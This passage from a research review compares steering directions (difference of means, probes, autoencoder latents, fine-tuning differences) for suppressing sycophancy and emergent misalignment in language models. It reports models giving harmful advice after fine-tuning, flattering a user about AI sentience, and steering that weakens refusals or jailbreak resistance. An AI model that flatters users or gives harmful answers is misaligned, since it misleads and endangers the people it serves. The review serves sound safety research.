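Without steering, Gemma had an average score of 1.01 and chose the matching answer 59.7% of the time, while Qwen had an average score of 3.00 and chose it 84% of the time.

The role vectors were built without sycophancy data, but choosing their strength required some. Kelkar and colleagues split the questions in half and tried four strengths in each direction on the tuning half. They picked the strength whose score differed most, in the expected direction, from the average for ten random vectors of the same strength. They repeated this on five splits, then took the strength chosen most often and tested it on three more splits. The tuning and test questions weren't fully separate, since 12% to 15% of the test questions in each split had appeared in the tuning half of another.

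| Direction | Gemma, score | Gemma, matching answers | Qwen, score | Qwen, matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built vector, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |
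| Random, at the purpose-built vector's strength | −0.22 | −0.5 points | −1.10 | −5.3 points |

On average, the three roles lowered the score by 68% as much as the purpose-built vector in Gemma and by 98% as much in Qwen. If one instead counts the answers that the model would choose, the roles slightly outdo the purpose-built vector in Gemma (9.2 points against 8.9) but have only 62% of its effect in Qwen. The Judge vector accounts for much of the gap between the two Qwen figures. It lowers Qwen's average score from 3.00 to 1.30, but at 1.30 Qwen still favours the matching answer on average. Many of its choices therefore stay the same, and the 98% overstates the change a user would notice.

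The Qwen result is also harder to interpret because random vectors lowered sycophancy there too. Their effects varied so much that the three roles lay only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma, where random vectors hardly changed the score. If the random effects in Qwen followed a normal distribution, about one random vector in seven would match the Judge and one in twenty the Devil's Advocate. Random vectors at the strength of the purpose-built vector also produced more than half of its effect in Qwen. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that part of the Qwen result, for both the role vectors and the purpose-built one, may come from the model's general sensitivity to being disturbed.

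A sceptical direction might also work by making the model contradict everything. To check, they gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, it stated the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it did without steering and with the purpose-built vector. With Devil's Advocate, 13 answers were correct and three were unclear. The check would catch a model that had become extremely contrarian, but would miss most milder cases. A single AI system graded the answers and was not blinded to which vector had produced each one, and most of the saved answers broke off at 500 characters.

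### Role names as a guide to direction

If a role's name predicted its effect, steering toward agreeable roles should increase sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues tried Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator. In Gemma, the three roles changed the sycophancy score by an average of only +0.03, and the results were inconsistent across test splits. Qwen had little room for an increase because it already agreed with the user 84% of the time. At the strength that tuning selected for Pacifist, Qwen broke down and repeated "the truth that is the truth". For Peacekeeper and Collaborator, tuning selected steering away from the role, so those runs didn't test the prediction.

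Two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in both models, but Gemma became less sycophantic when steered towards them and Qwen when steered away from them. Choosing the direction from a role's name, without tuning, could therefore steer Qwen the wrong way. Kelkar and colleagues left both roles out of their main averages, so the 68% and 98% apply to three selected roles, not to sceptical characters in general.

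The assistant axis also reduced sycophancy, by 0.38 in Gemma and by 2.41 in Qwen, where it beat every other vector in the table. If it kept the sign that Lu and colleagues gave it, it pushed the model towards the default assistant, whereas the role vectors push away from it. Steering Qwen in either direction would then make it less sycophantic, which fits the idea that disturbance causes part of the reduction.

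### What a low cosine similarity leaves open

None of the role vectors has an absolute cosine similarity above 0.17 to the purpose-built vector. Kelkar and colleagues rightly do not conclude from this that the roles reduce sycophancy by a different mechanism.

Suppose a later layer adds two dimensions of the activation and makes the model agree when the sum is high. Steering by either (−1, 0) or (0, −1) lowers the sum by 1, even though the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0. Similarity at the steered layer therefore doesn't show whether two directions act through the same later computation.

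A small overlap can also matter more than its size suggests. If a role vector of length one has a cosine similarity of 0.17 with the purpose-built vector, its component along that vector is 0.17 and its component at right angles is 0.98. The smaller component could still produce much of the effect if the model is far more sensitive to it. This might happen in Qwen, where the overlap points away from sycophancy. In Gemma the overlap is zero or points towards sycophancy, so the reduction there probably comes from the rest of the vector.

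The purpose-built vector is also only one estimate of a sycophancy direction. Kelkar and colleagues extracted it at the last token of multiple-choice questions, while the role vectors average over free-form answers. As with Braun's vectors, low similarity between them could partly reflect this difference in format. To show that the vectors work through separate mechanisms, an experimenter would have to block one path in the later layers and see which vector stops working.

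### Restoring the assistant in a misaligned model

The role experiments used ordinary chat models. The strongest evidence on misalignment acquired in training comes from OpenAI, where Dupre la Tour returned to the GPT-4o autoencoder in December 2025. The earlier search had covered latents, including the toxic persona latent, that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. This time he took the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most and added each one back to the misaligned models.

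Adding several of these latents restored aligned behaviour. The latent that had fallen furthest worked best, bringing both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. All the other latents that restored alignment increased incoherence.

In web text, this latent is most active on instructional and explanatory writing. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and no other latent is as active there. It is also more active when the model answers a question as an assistant than when it answers the same question as a user. Dupre la Tour therefore calls it the "assistant persona" latent. Several of the other nine strongest restoring latents also concern giving answers or advice, but others concern sad news, quotations in official announcements and formal documents.

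Vetter and colleagues found similar latents in open models. The table compares restoring a latent with subtracting one in models trained on harmful medical advice. The middle column gives the lowest rate that subtraction achieved.

| Model | Misaligned answers before | After subtracting a latent | After restoring a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 2.9% (propagandistic praise) | 1.7% (assistant role claims) |
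| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% or 25.4% | 3.8% (jailbreak detector) | 2.5% (safety and consent warning) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 0.4% (megalomaniacal declarations) | 1.3% (polite uncertainty) |

The two approaches differed by two or three answers out of about 240, so neither is clearly better. Both were less reliable on models trained on bad security advice. Neither reduced incoherence, so the unusually coherent recovery in GPT-4o may be specific to that one latent.

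### Directions that protect and directions that drive

Dupre la Tour also ran the reverse test, subtracting the restoring latents from the original GPT-4o. Many of the latents that were best at restoring alignment had only a limited ability to cause misalignment, whereas the toxic persona latent can both cause misalignment and reduce it. He calls latents like the toxic one drivers of misalignment and the restoring ones protective.

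A toy model shows how this asymmetry can arise. Let D be the strength of a malicious character, P the strength of the assistant character, and the malice in the answers

M = max(0, D − P)

| Model | D | P | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Original, assistant removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, malicious character added | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Misaligned | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Misaligned, malicious character removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
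| Misaligned, assistant added | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing the assistant character from the original model does nothing, because that model has no malicious character to take over. Adding the assistant character to the misaligned model removes all the malice, although P doesn't measure malice.

An experimenter can therefore suppress a trait by steering along a direction that does not represent it. Wang and colleagues, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu, require a latent to induce misalignment before they select it. Rules like these could exclude a protective latent, no matter how well it repairs a misaligned model.

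Lu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Pushing a model away from the assistant character mostly gave it an invented human biography, a software-like name or a mystical style of speech. It increased harmful answers to jailbreaks only slightly. They note that the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, though the demon role leads to more harm. Moving away from the assistant allows other characters to appear, but something else determines which one does.

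*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) disputes part of this account, arguing that emergent misalignment amplifies a malicious persona rather than eroding alignment. It measures erosion along the average activation difference between a chat model and its pretrained version. That difference includes everything chat training changed, so a drop in one assistant latent might barely affect this measure. Amplification and erosion could also happen together, as they appear to in GPT-4o.

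A more serious doubt is whether restoring latents protect against misalignment at all. A strong push towards sober, practical prose might suppress a villain's voice but leave the misaligned disposition in place, which would explain why latents for sad news and official quotations work too. Calm but dangerous medical advice is also instructional writing, so the assistant latent would not obviously correct a wrong dose. Dupre la Tour reports scores for misalignment and incoherence, but neither would show whether the restored models also stopped giving bad advice in the field they had been trained on.

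### Coherence and the loss of other voices

Subtracting a malicious character doesn't specify what should replace it. Adding the assistant character moves the model towards a state it has been extensively trained in, which may be why the text stays coherent. Not every wanted character has this advantage, since Qwen collapsed under the Pacifist vector. Izawa and colleagues also found that pushing a model towards a persona usually damages coherence sooner than pushing it away from one.

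Lu and colleagues reduce the damage further by steering only when the model has strayed. Their method, activation capping, applies Herbster and colleagues' target rule to the assistant axis and sets the target at the threshold. They used it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using these tests, so results on new questions could be somewhat worse.

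Capping also reduced a dangerous kind of sycophancy in a replayed conversation. A simulated user came to believe he was uncovering a theory of AI sentience, and Qwen told him, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour.

But models also leave the assistant character for good reasons. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular authorial voice move the model away from the assistant, just as pressure to discuss its own consciousness does. A cap limits both kinds of movement, and none of the four tests measures fiction. When they steered the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 towards the assistant, it described itself as creative, curious or open-minded less often. In GPT-4o, raising the assistant latent made answers "clear, neutral, practical advice", and lowering it made them "creative, abstract, and whimsical". *Many Are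 My Names* (2026) suggests that models use some of the same machinery to distinguish the assistant from a role-played character as they use to distinguish it from a story. If so, steering hard enough to remove an unwanted persona could also make the villains a model writes for a novelist less vivid.

The loss may be only partial. With capping, Qwen still agreed to play a broker of insider information, but it refused or redirected the unethical requests. That is close to the ideal outcome, though the evidence is a single conversation.

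Some useful roles are nearly the opposite of the assistant. For example, developers test chatbots on simulated users, but a language model playing a user tends to be more patient and helpful than a real customer. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) computed a direction for the user role and found that it points away from 20 assistant-like traits, such as being helpful and explanatory. With steering towards the user role, the simulated user abandoned 67% of conversations, up from 48%, and moderate steering strengths made this behaviour more realistic. Permanent steering towards the assistant would work against that, so a developer who uses one model for both jobs would need to turn the steering off for the simulated user.

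## How the sources compare on the same test

Results for contrastive vectors, probes, autoencoder latents and fine-tuning differences mostly can't be compared directly, because nearly every experiment used its own model, questions and judge. A few studies test two or more of these sources under the same protocol. Most of those studies steer towards harmless concepts, and sycophancy is the only misaligned trait they cover in any detail.

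### AxBench and its 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a large early comparison on the 2B and 9B chat versions of Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the published labels of autoencoder latents. In every steering test, they tried to induce one of these concepts in the models' answers to ordinary instructions.

Each concept had 72 example answers that showed it and 72 that didn't. GPT-4o-mini wrote the first set and Gemma itself wrote the second, and the instructions for each set were chosen separately. The difference of means and the probe could therefore pick up differences between the two models and between their instructions. The persona-vector recipe avoids this problem because one model writes both sets of answers, using the same questions.

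Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any of the three is 0

An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5, and a fluent, helpful answer that ignores the concept gets 0. The results in the table are averages over two layers in each model.

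| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Range of steering scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.158–0.322 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.140–0.191 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.132–0.186 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 | 0.083–0.128 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.091–0.108 |
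| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.698–1.075 |

Probes matched the difference of means at detecting concepts but steered less than half as well, which agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's comparison at a fixed level of side effects. Choosing the autoencoder latent that best separated the labelled examples also improved detection, raising the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but slightly lowered the steering score.

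All the fixed directions in the table steered weakly. A direction that Wu and colleagues trained jointly for detection and steering reached 0.543, more than twice the score of the difference of means. Prompting scored higher still, but chat models learn to follow instructions, so its lead at inducing a concept is weak evidence that an instruction could repair a misaligned model.

The choice of concepts both helps and hurts the autoencoder. Each concept comes from a latent's label, so a matching latent always exists, which isn't guaranteed for malice. But a language model wrote those labels from the text that activates each latent, and a label can be wrong or too narrow. The difference of means and the probe learn from text written to fit the label, while the latent is fixed and may not match it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels account for at least part of the autoencoders'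 low score.

### Better latents, and a different ranking

A latent can recognise a word without making the model use it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a Gemma 2 latent that is highly active on the word "primary". Strong steering towards it makes the model repeat "school", as though continuing a sentence that had just reached "primary". Steering towards another latent, which promotes the word "hair", produces a coherent passage about a girl with messy hair.

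Their test for useful latents needs one extra run of the model. They first project the latent's decoder vector onto the vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then raise the latent while the model reads "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If that token has rank r among V tokens and probability p, then

P = (1 − r/V) p

The latent's output score is how much P increases when the latent goes up. The table compares latents above different output-score thresholds with the published AxBench results for Gemma 2 9B.

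| Direction | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE latents, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

With the strictest filter, latents beat the difference of means at both layers. But at layer 31, most of the gain over AxBench appears before any filtering. Arad and colleagues also set the steering strength differently, scaling it to the most active latent on the prompt, so part of the improvement probably comes from how they applied the latents. They compared their scores with the published result for the difference of means and did not rerun that method with their own procedure.

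The filter also removes concepts from the latents' average, because each concept has only one latent. The average for the difference of means still covers all 500 concepts. If the remaining concepts are easier to induce, the comparison favours the latents. The results are strong evidence that the choice of latent matters, but weaker evidence that a well-chosen latent beats a difference of means.

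This filter might remove the right latent for malice, because it favors latents that promote particular words, and a malicious character has no single word like "hair". Arad and colleagues found high output scores mainly in the last third of the layers, whereas OpenAI's toxic persona latent comes from the middle layer of GPT-4o. Attribution doesn't have this limitation, because it scores latents by their estimated effect on a whole harmful answer.

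In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the latents' labels with tags that users had given Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They matched latents to tags by measuring how often each latent was active in the posts. They then steered Gemma 2 9B at 20 strengths and chose the best strength for each latent by cross-validation. On several forums, the latents scored close to AxBench's result for a light form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better.

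Results changed little when Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the output score from their procedure, so the new labels seem to matter more than the filter. But the new concepts are simpler, and prompting also did better on them, which suggests that some of the gain comes from an easier test. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen believe it used a single strength for all latents.

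*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) confirms that choosing the latents with the highest statistical detection scores is not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about as well as the top-scoring ones, so a behaviour may be spread over several latents that a simple ranking would leave out.

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) uses how closely a latent's decoder vector resembles its neighbours to predict how strongly the latent must be steered. The best rank correlation was −0.546. In Qwen3-8B, the measure helped predict whether a latent could steer at all, but not how strongly the responsive latents had to be steered. An experimenter can use it to shorten the search, but still has to test the latents.

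### Direct comparisons on sycophancy

*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares probe weights with the difference of means on six behaviours from Panickssery and colleagues' data. The comparison used layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B and 50 test prompts per behaviour.

They also combined each method with an autoencoder to try to remove differences unrelated to the behaviour. They kept the latents whose activation differed most between the two classes, set the rest to zero, and rebuilt the activations before computing the direction. They tried keeping 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 of the 131,072 latents.

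The table shows how much the share of answers matching the target rose after steering, in percentage points. For the filtered methods, it gives the range over the four settings.

| Behaviour | Probe | Difference of means | Probe, filtered | Difference of means, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 24 | 38 | 4–12 | 36–46 |
| Refusal | 32 | 34 | 30–34 | 26–32 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 16 | 16–20 | 20–26 |
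| Survival instinct | 10 | 14 | 2–16 | 18–22 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 8 | 2 | 6–16 | 4–10 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 14 | 6–12 | 10–18 |

The probe and the difference of means tied on sycophancy. The test has 50 prompts, so each answer counts for two points, and most of the two methods' other differences amount to only a few answers. The filter improved the difference of means for sycophancy at every setting, but only by two to five answers. It also made the probe much worse for coordination with other AIs. Zhao and colleagues steer by adding the vector for a behaviour, so these figures are best read as evidence about inducing behaviours.

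A comparison from January 2026 does concern suppression, but it uses the directions mainly to find prompts, not to steer activations. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, use a persona direction v to search for a short prompt that moves the model away from the persona. If e(t) is the activation at the last token after prompt t, the search looks for a high value of

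f(t) = −(e(t)·v) / |e(t)|

The search keeps 100 candidate prompts of eight tokens each, attaches them to training questions, and swaps tokens according to the gradient, repeating this 1,000 times. It also favours prompts to which the model assigns a high probability.

One version computes the direction v from a difference of means. The other takes the 20 autoencoder latents whose activation differs most between examples with and without the persona, scales each latent's encoder weights by that difference, and adds them up. Most latent steering uses decoder vectors, but encoder weights suit this search because v only has to detect the persona.

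Saini and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on questions with two or more fixed answers. The table gives the average share of unwanted answers across the three models.

| Method | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Preference for immediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80.2% | 51.5% | 55.7% |
| Handwritten instruction | 74.2% | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| Difference of means, steering activations | 71.2% | 48.3% | 48.8% |
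| Prompt found with difference of means | 54.4% | 45.9% | 37.2% |
| Prompt found with SAE latents | 56.8% | 45.6% | 36.8% |
| Prompt found with a random direction | 80.1% | 69.1% | 53.3% |

The two sources produced almost equally good prompts. How the researchers used the difference of means mattered far more than the source. Searching for a prompt with it cut sycophancy by 26 points, while steering with the same kind of vector cut it by 9. The random direction had practically no effect on sycophancy, so the search needs a meaningful direction or some other guide. In Gemma, the best result, 58.7%, came from a search that lowered the sycophancy score directly, without a persona direction.

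Some of the prompts make the drop in sycophancy hard to interpret. One that worked on Llama reads "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," which has no obvious connection with honesty. Saini and colleagues found that others just added the letter B. The sycophantic answer was often A, so making B more likely lowers the sycophancy score without making the model's answers more independent of the user's opinion.

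Saini and colleagues treat a score of 50% as perfect neutrality, but if the sycophantic answer were A in exactly half the questions, a model that always chose B would also score 50%. They did find that the prompts from autoencoder latents made words such as "However" more likely, which looks more like real disagreement. Free-form answers would be a better test.

### Steering diffusion models

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) compared more sources at once in *Steering Without Breaking*, using diffusion language models. These models start from corrupted text and refine all positions together over many steps, whereas the models discussed so far write one token at a time. Zhou and colleagues steered two small models with 124 million parameters, MDLM and SEDD, and two larger ones, LLaDA (8 billion) and DREAM (7 billion). The targets were positive sentiment, sport as a topic, and a formal or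 informal style.

Each source was tested at 20 steering strengths, with 200 texts generated at each. Among the strengths whose texts passed limits on quality, the one chosen gave the highest confidence from a classifier for the target. Fluency could fall to half its original value, and the limit on improbable text was not applied to the contrastive, probe and principal-component directions in MDLM and SEDD.

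The table gives the classifier's confidence in percent, followed by fluency on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged over the three targets. The autoencoder row uses constant steering, like the other rows.

| Direction | MDLM | SEDD | LLaDA | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 / 2.32 | 33.4 / 2.23 | 35.1 / 3.56 | 30.8 / 3.75 |
| SAE latents | 89.5 / 2.06 | 97.7 / 2.00 | 95.0 / 2.56 | 99.5 / 2.05 |
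| Contrastive vector | 69.9 / 1.34 | 97.1 / 2.12 | 52.8 / 3.41 | 95.5 / 2.96 |
| Probe weights | 80.2 / 1.21 | 92.5 / 1.86 | 44.9 / 3.55 | 90.0 / 2.79 |
| First principal component | 26.4 / 1.39 | 41.0 / 2.25 | 41.7 / 3.54 | 45.0 / 2.84 |

Autoencoder latents induced the targets most strongly in all four models, but they were clearly the best source only in MDLM. In DREAM, the contrastive vector came within four points of the latents and kept the text much more fluent. In LLaDA, latents raised confidence in the target by 60 points, compared with 18 for contrastive vectors and 10 for probes, though the vectors and probes left fluency almost unchanged. Those two may have been applied too weakly, in which case the gap would reflect the range of strengths more than the directions themselves.

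The SAE method in this experiment is more elaborate than subtracting one toxic persona latent. Zhou and colleagues used labelled examples to choose 20 latents, then shifted each by its average difference between the two classes. This is a contrastive difference limited to 20 latents, much like Zhao and colleagues' filtered vectors, so its success supports combining the two sources more than it supports using autoencoders alone.

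The finding that the best source depends on the model probably carries over to ordinary language models, but the effect sizes may not. A diffusion model revises the whole text repeatedly, so steering acts on every position at every step. Zhou and colleagues improved the balance between control and quality by steering mainly at the steps where a target attribute was forming, which has no direct equivalent in a model that writes each token once. Sentiment, topic and style are also easier to recognise than malice, and the experiment only induced them rather than suppressing them.

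### How different vectors affect safety

Few studies of side effects compare sources, but several find the same problem with different sources. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reviews this work. In 2025, Korznikov and colleagues found that steering with either random vectors or autoencoder latents can make models comply with more harmful requests. Siu and colleagues extended the evaluation to nine other aspects of safety that same year.

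Contrastive vectors can cause similar damage. The review cites 2026 work by Li and colleagues in which contrastive activation addition made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Xiong and colleagues found the same for useful vectors, such as those that reduce refusals of innocent requests or make a model answer in a fixed data format. Since even a formatting vector can have this effect, an experimenter can't judge a vector's safety by its purpose.

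Similarity to the refusal direction, which other work links to the loss of safety, can't easily explain the effect of random vectors. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096 = 0.016 with any given direction, and it is as likely to point away from refusal as towards it. Adding a random vector as long as the activation itself would typically move the activation along the refusal direction by less than 2% of that length. General disruption of the later layers is a more plausible cause, though refusals could also be unusually sensitive to small changes.

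Random vectors belong in safety tests as well as tests of effectiveness. If a latent and a random vector of equal strength weaken refusals equally, the damage comes from the strength of the steering, and a better latent won't fix it. If the latent weakens them more, the experimenter should look for another latent or correct the direction of the current one.

Fine-tuning differences from misaligned models carry the misalignment by design, so adding them can be harmful. In Qwen3.5-27B, adding the insecure-code vector produced harmful answers in all 16 categories of request that Cao and colleagues tested. Adding vectors from fine-tunes on bad medical, financial and sports advice also produced more harmful answers than the original model gave.

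Researchers disagree about how far the harm spreads beyond a vector's original subject. Korznikov and colleagues found limited spread, but Dunefsky and Cohan reported in 2025 that a vector that makes a model write vulnerable code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Dunefsky and Cohan obtained their vector by optimisation, so the source may explain part of the disagreement.

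### Pairings without a test

No published experiment appears to test all four sources by subtracting their directions from the same misaligned model. None seems to compare even two of the sources on how well they suppress malice. The strong results for autoencoder latents and the weaker ones for prompted differences of means come from different models and different fine-tunes.

The closest comparison on harmful behaviour uses directions to train a model instead of steering it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalised a model during reinforcement learning whenever a direction detected harmful content. Training with a difference of means, read from a frozen copy of the original model, produced less harmful answers than training with probes that the researchers kept updating, and the answers were equally useful. The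 frozen copy and the choice of direction could each explain the advantage, and the result doesn't show which direction a developer should subtract while a model writes.

Herbster and colleagues compared probe weights with difference of means for deception, but the two were too similar to show which works better. Autoencoder latents and fine-tuning differences have no comparable test against either.

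Sources have been compared most thoroughly on sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues compare probes with differences of means, and Saini and colleagues compare differences of means with latents as guides for finding prompts. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses probe weights throughout, so it compares places to steer, not sources. *Playing Devil's Advocate* compares role vectors with a targeted contrastive vector, and other studies compare prompt tokens with answer tokens. But no clear suppression result compares a fine-tuning difference with the other sources.

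No developer appears to have published a comparison of sources of steering directions on a model released in 2026. OpenAI's tests on GPT-4o compared ways of choosing latents, and academic groups ran the tests on newer open models such as Qwen3.5.

The table below collects the evidence on each source. "Inducing only" marks findings based on adding a direction to bring out a behaviour.

| Source | Data needed | Evidence of suppression | Known side effects | Main failure |
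|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Prompts or answers with and without the trait | Partial: removed 36% of trained misalignment in one Qwen model and reduced sycophancy in ordinary models | Can lower factual accuracy slightly and weaken resistance to jailbreaks | Includes tone, obedience and other differences between the two sets of text |
| Probe weights | Labelled activations with and without the trait | For deception: raised honesty from 46.2% to 79.4% in a misaligned Llama model. For malice: no test | Can reduce general abilities and cause repetition | The best detector may steer poorly (inducing only) |
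| SAE latent | A trained autoencoder and, usually, trait scores for choosing a latent | Strong for the best latents: cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 0.4% in Gemma 2 9B | Incoherent or shortened answers and weaker refusals (inducing only) | The trait may have no latent of its own, and the best latent is hard to find |
| Fine-tuning difference | The original model, a misaligned copy and the same text for both | Limited: moderate reduction in a vision-language model, and mixed results in Qwen and Llama | Disrupted output at some layers; unwanted programming content (inducing only) | Includes the subject and format of the training data and may not match misalignment from another cause |
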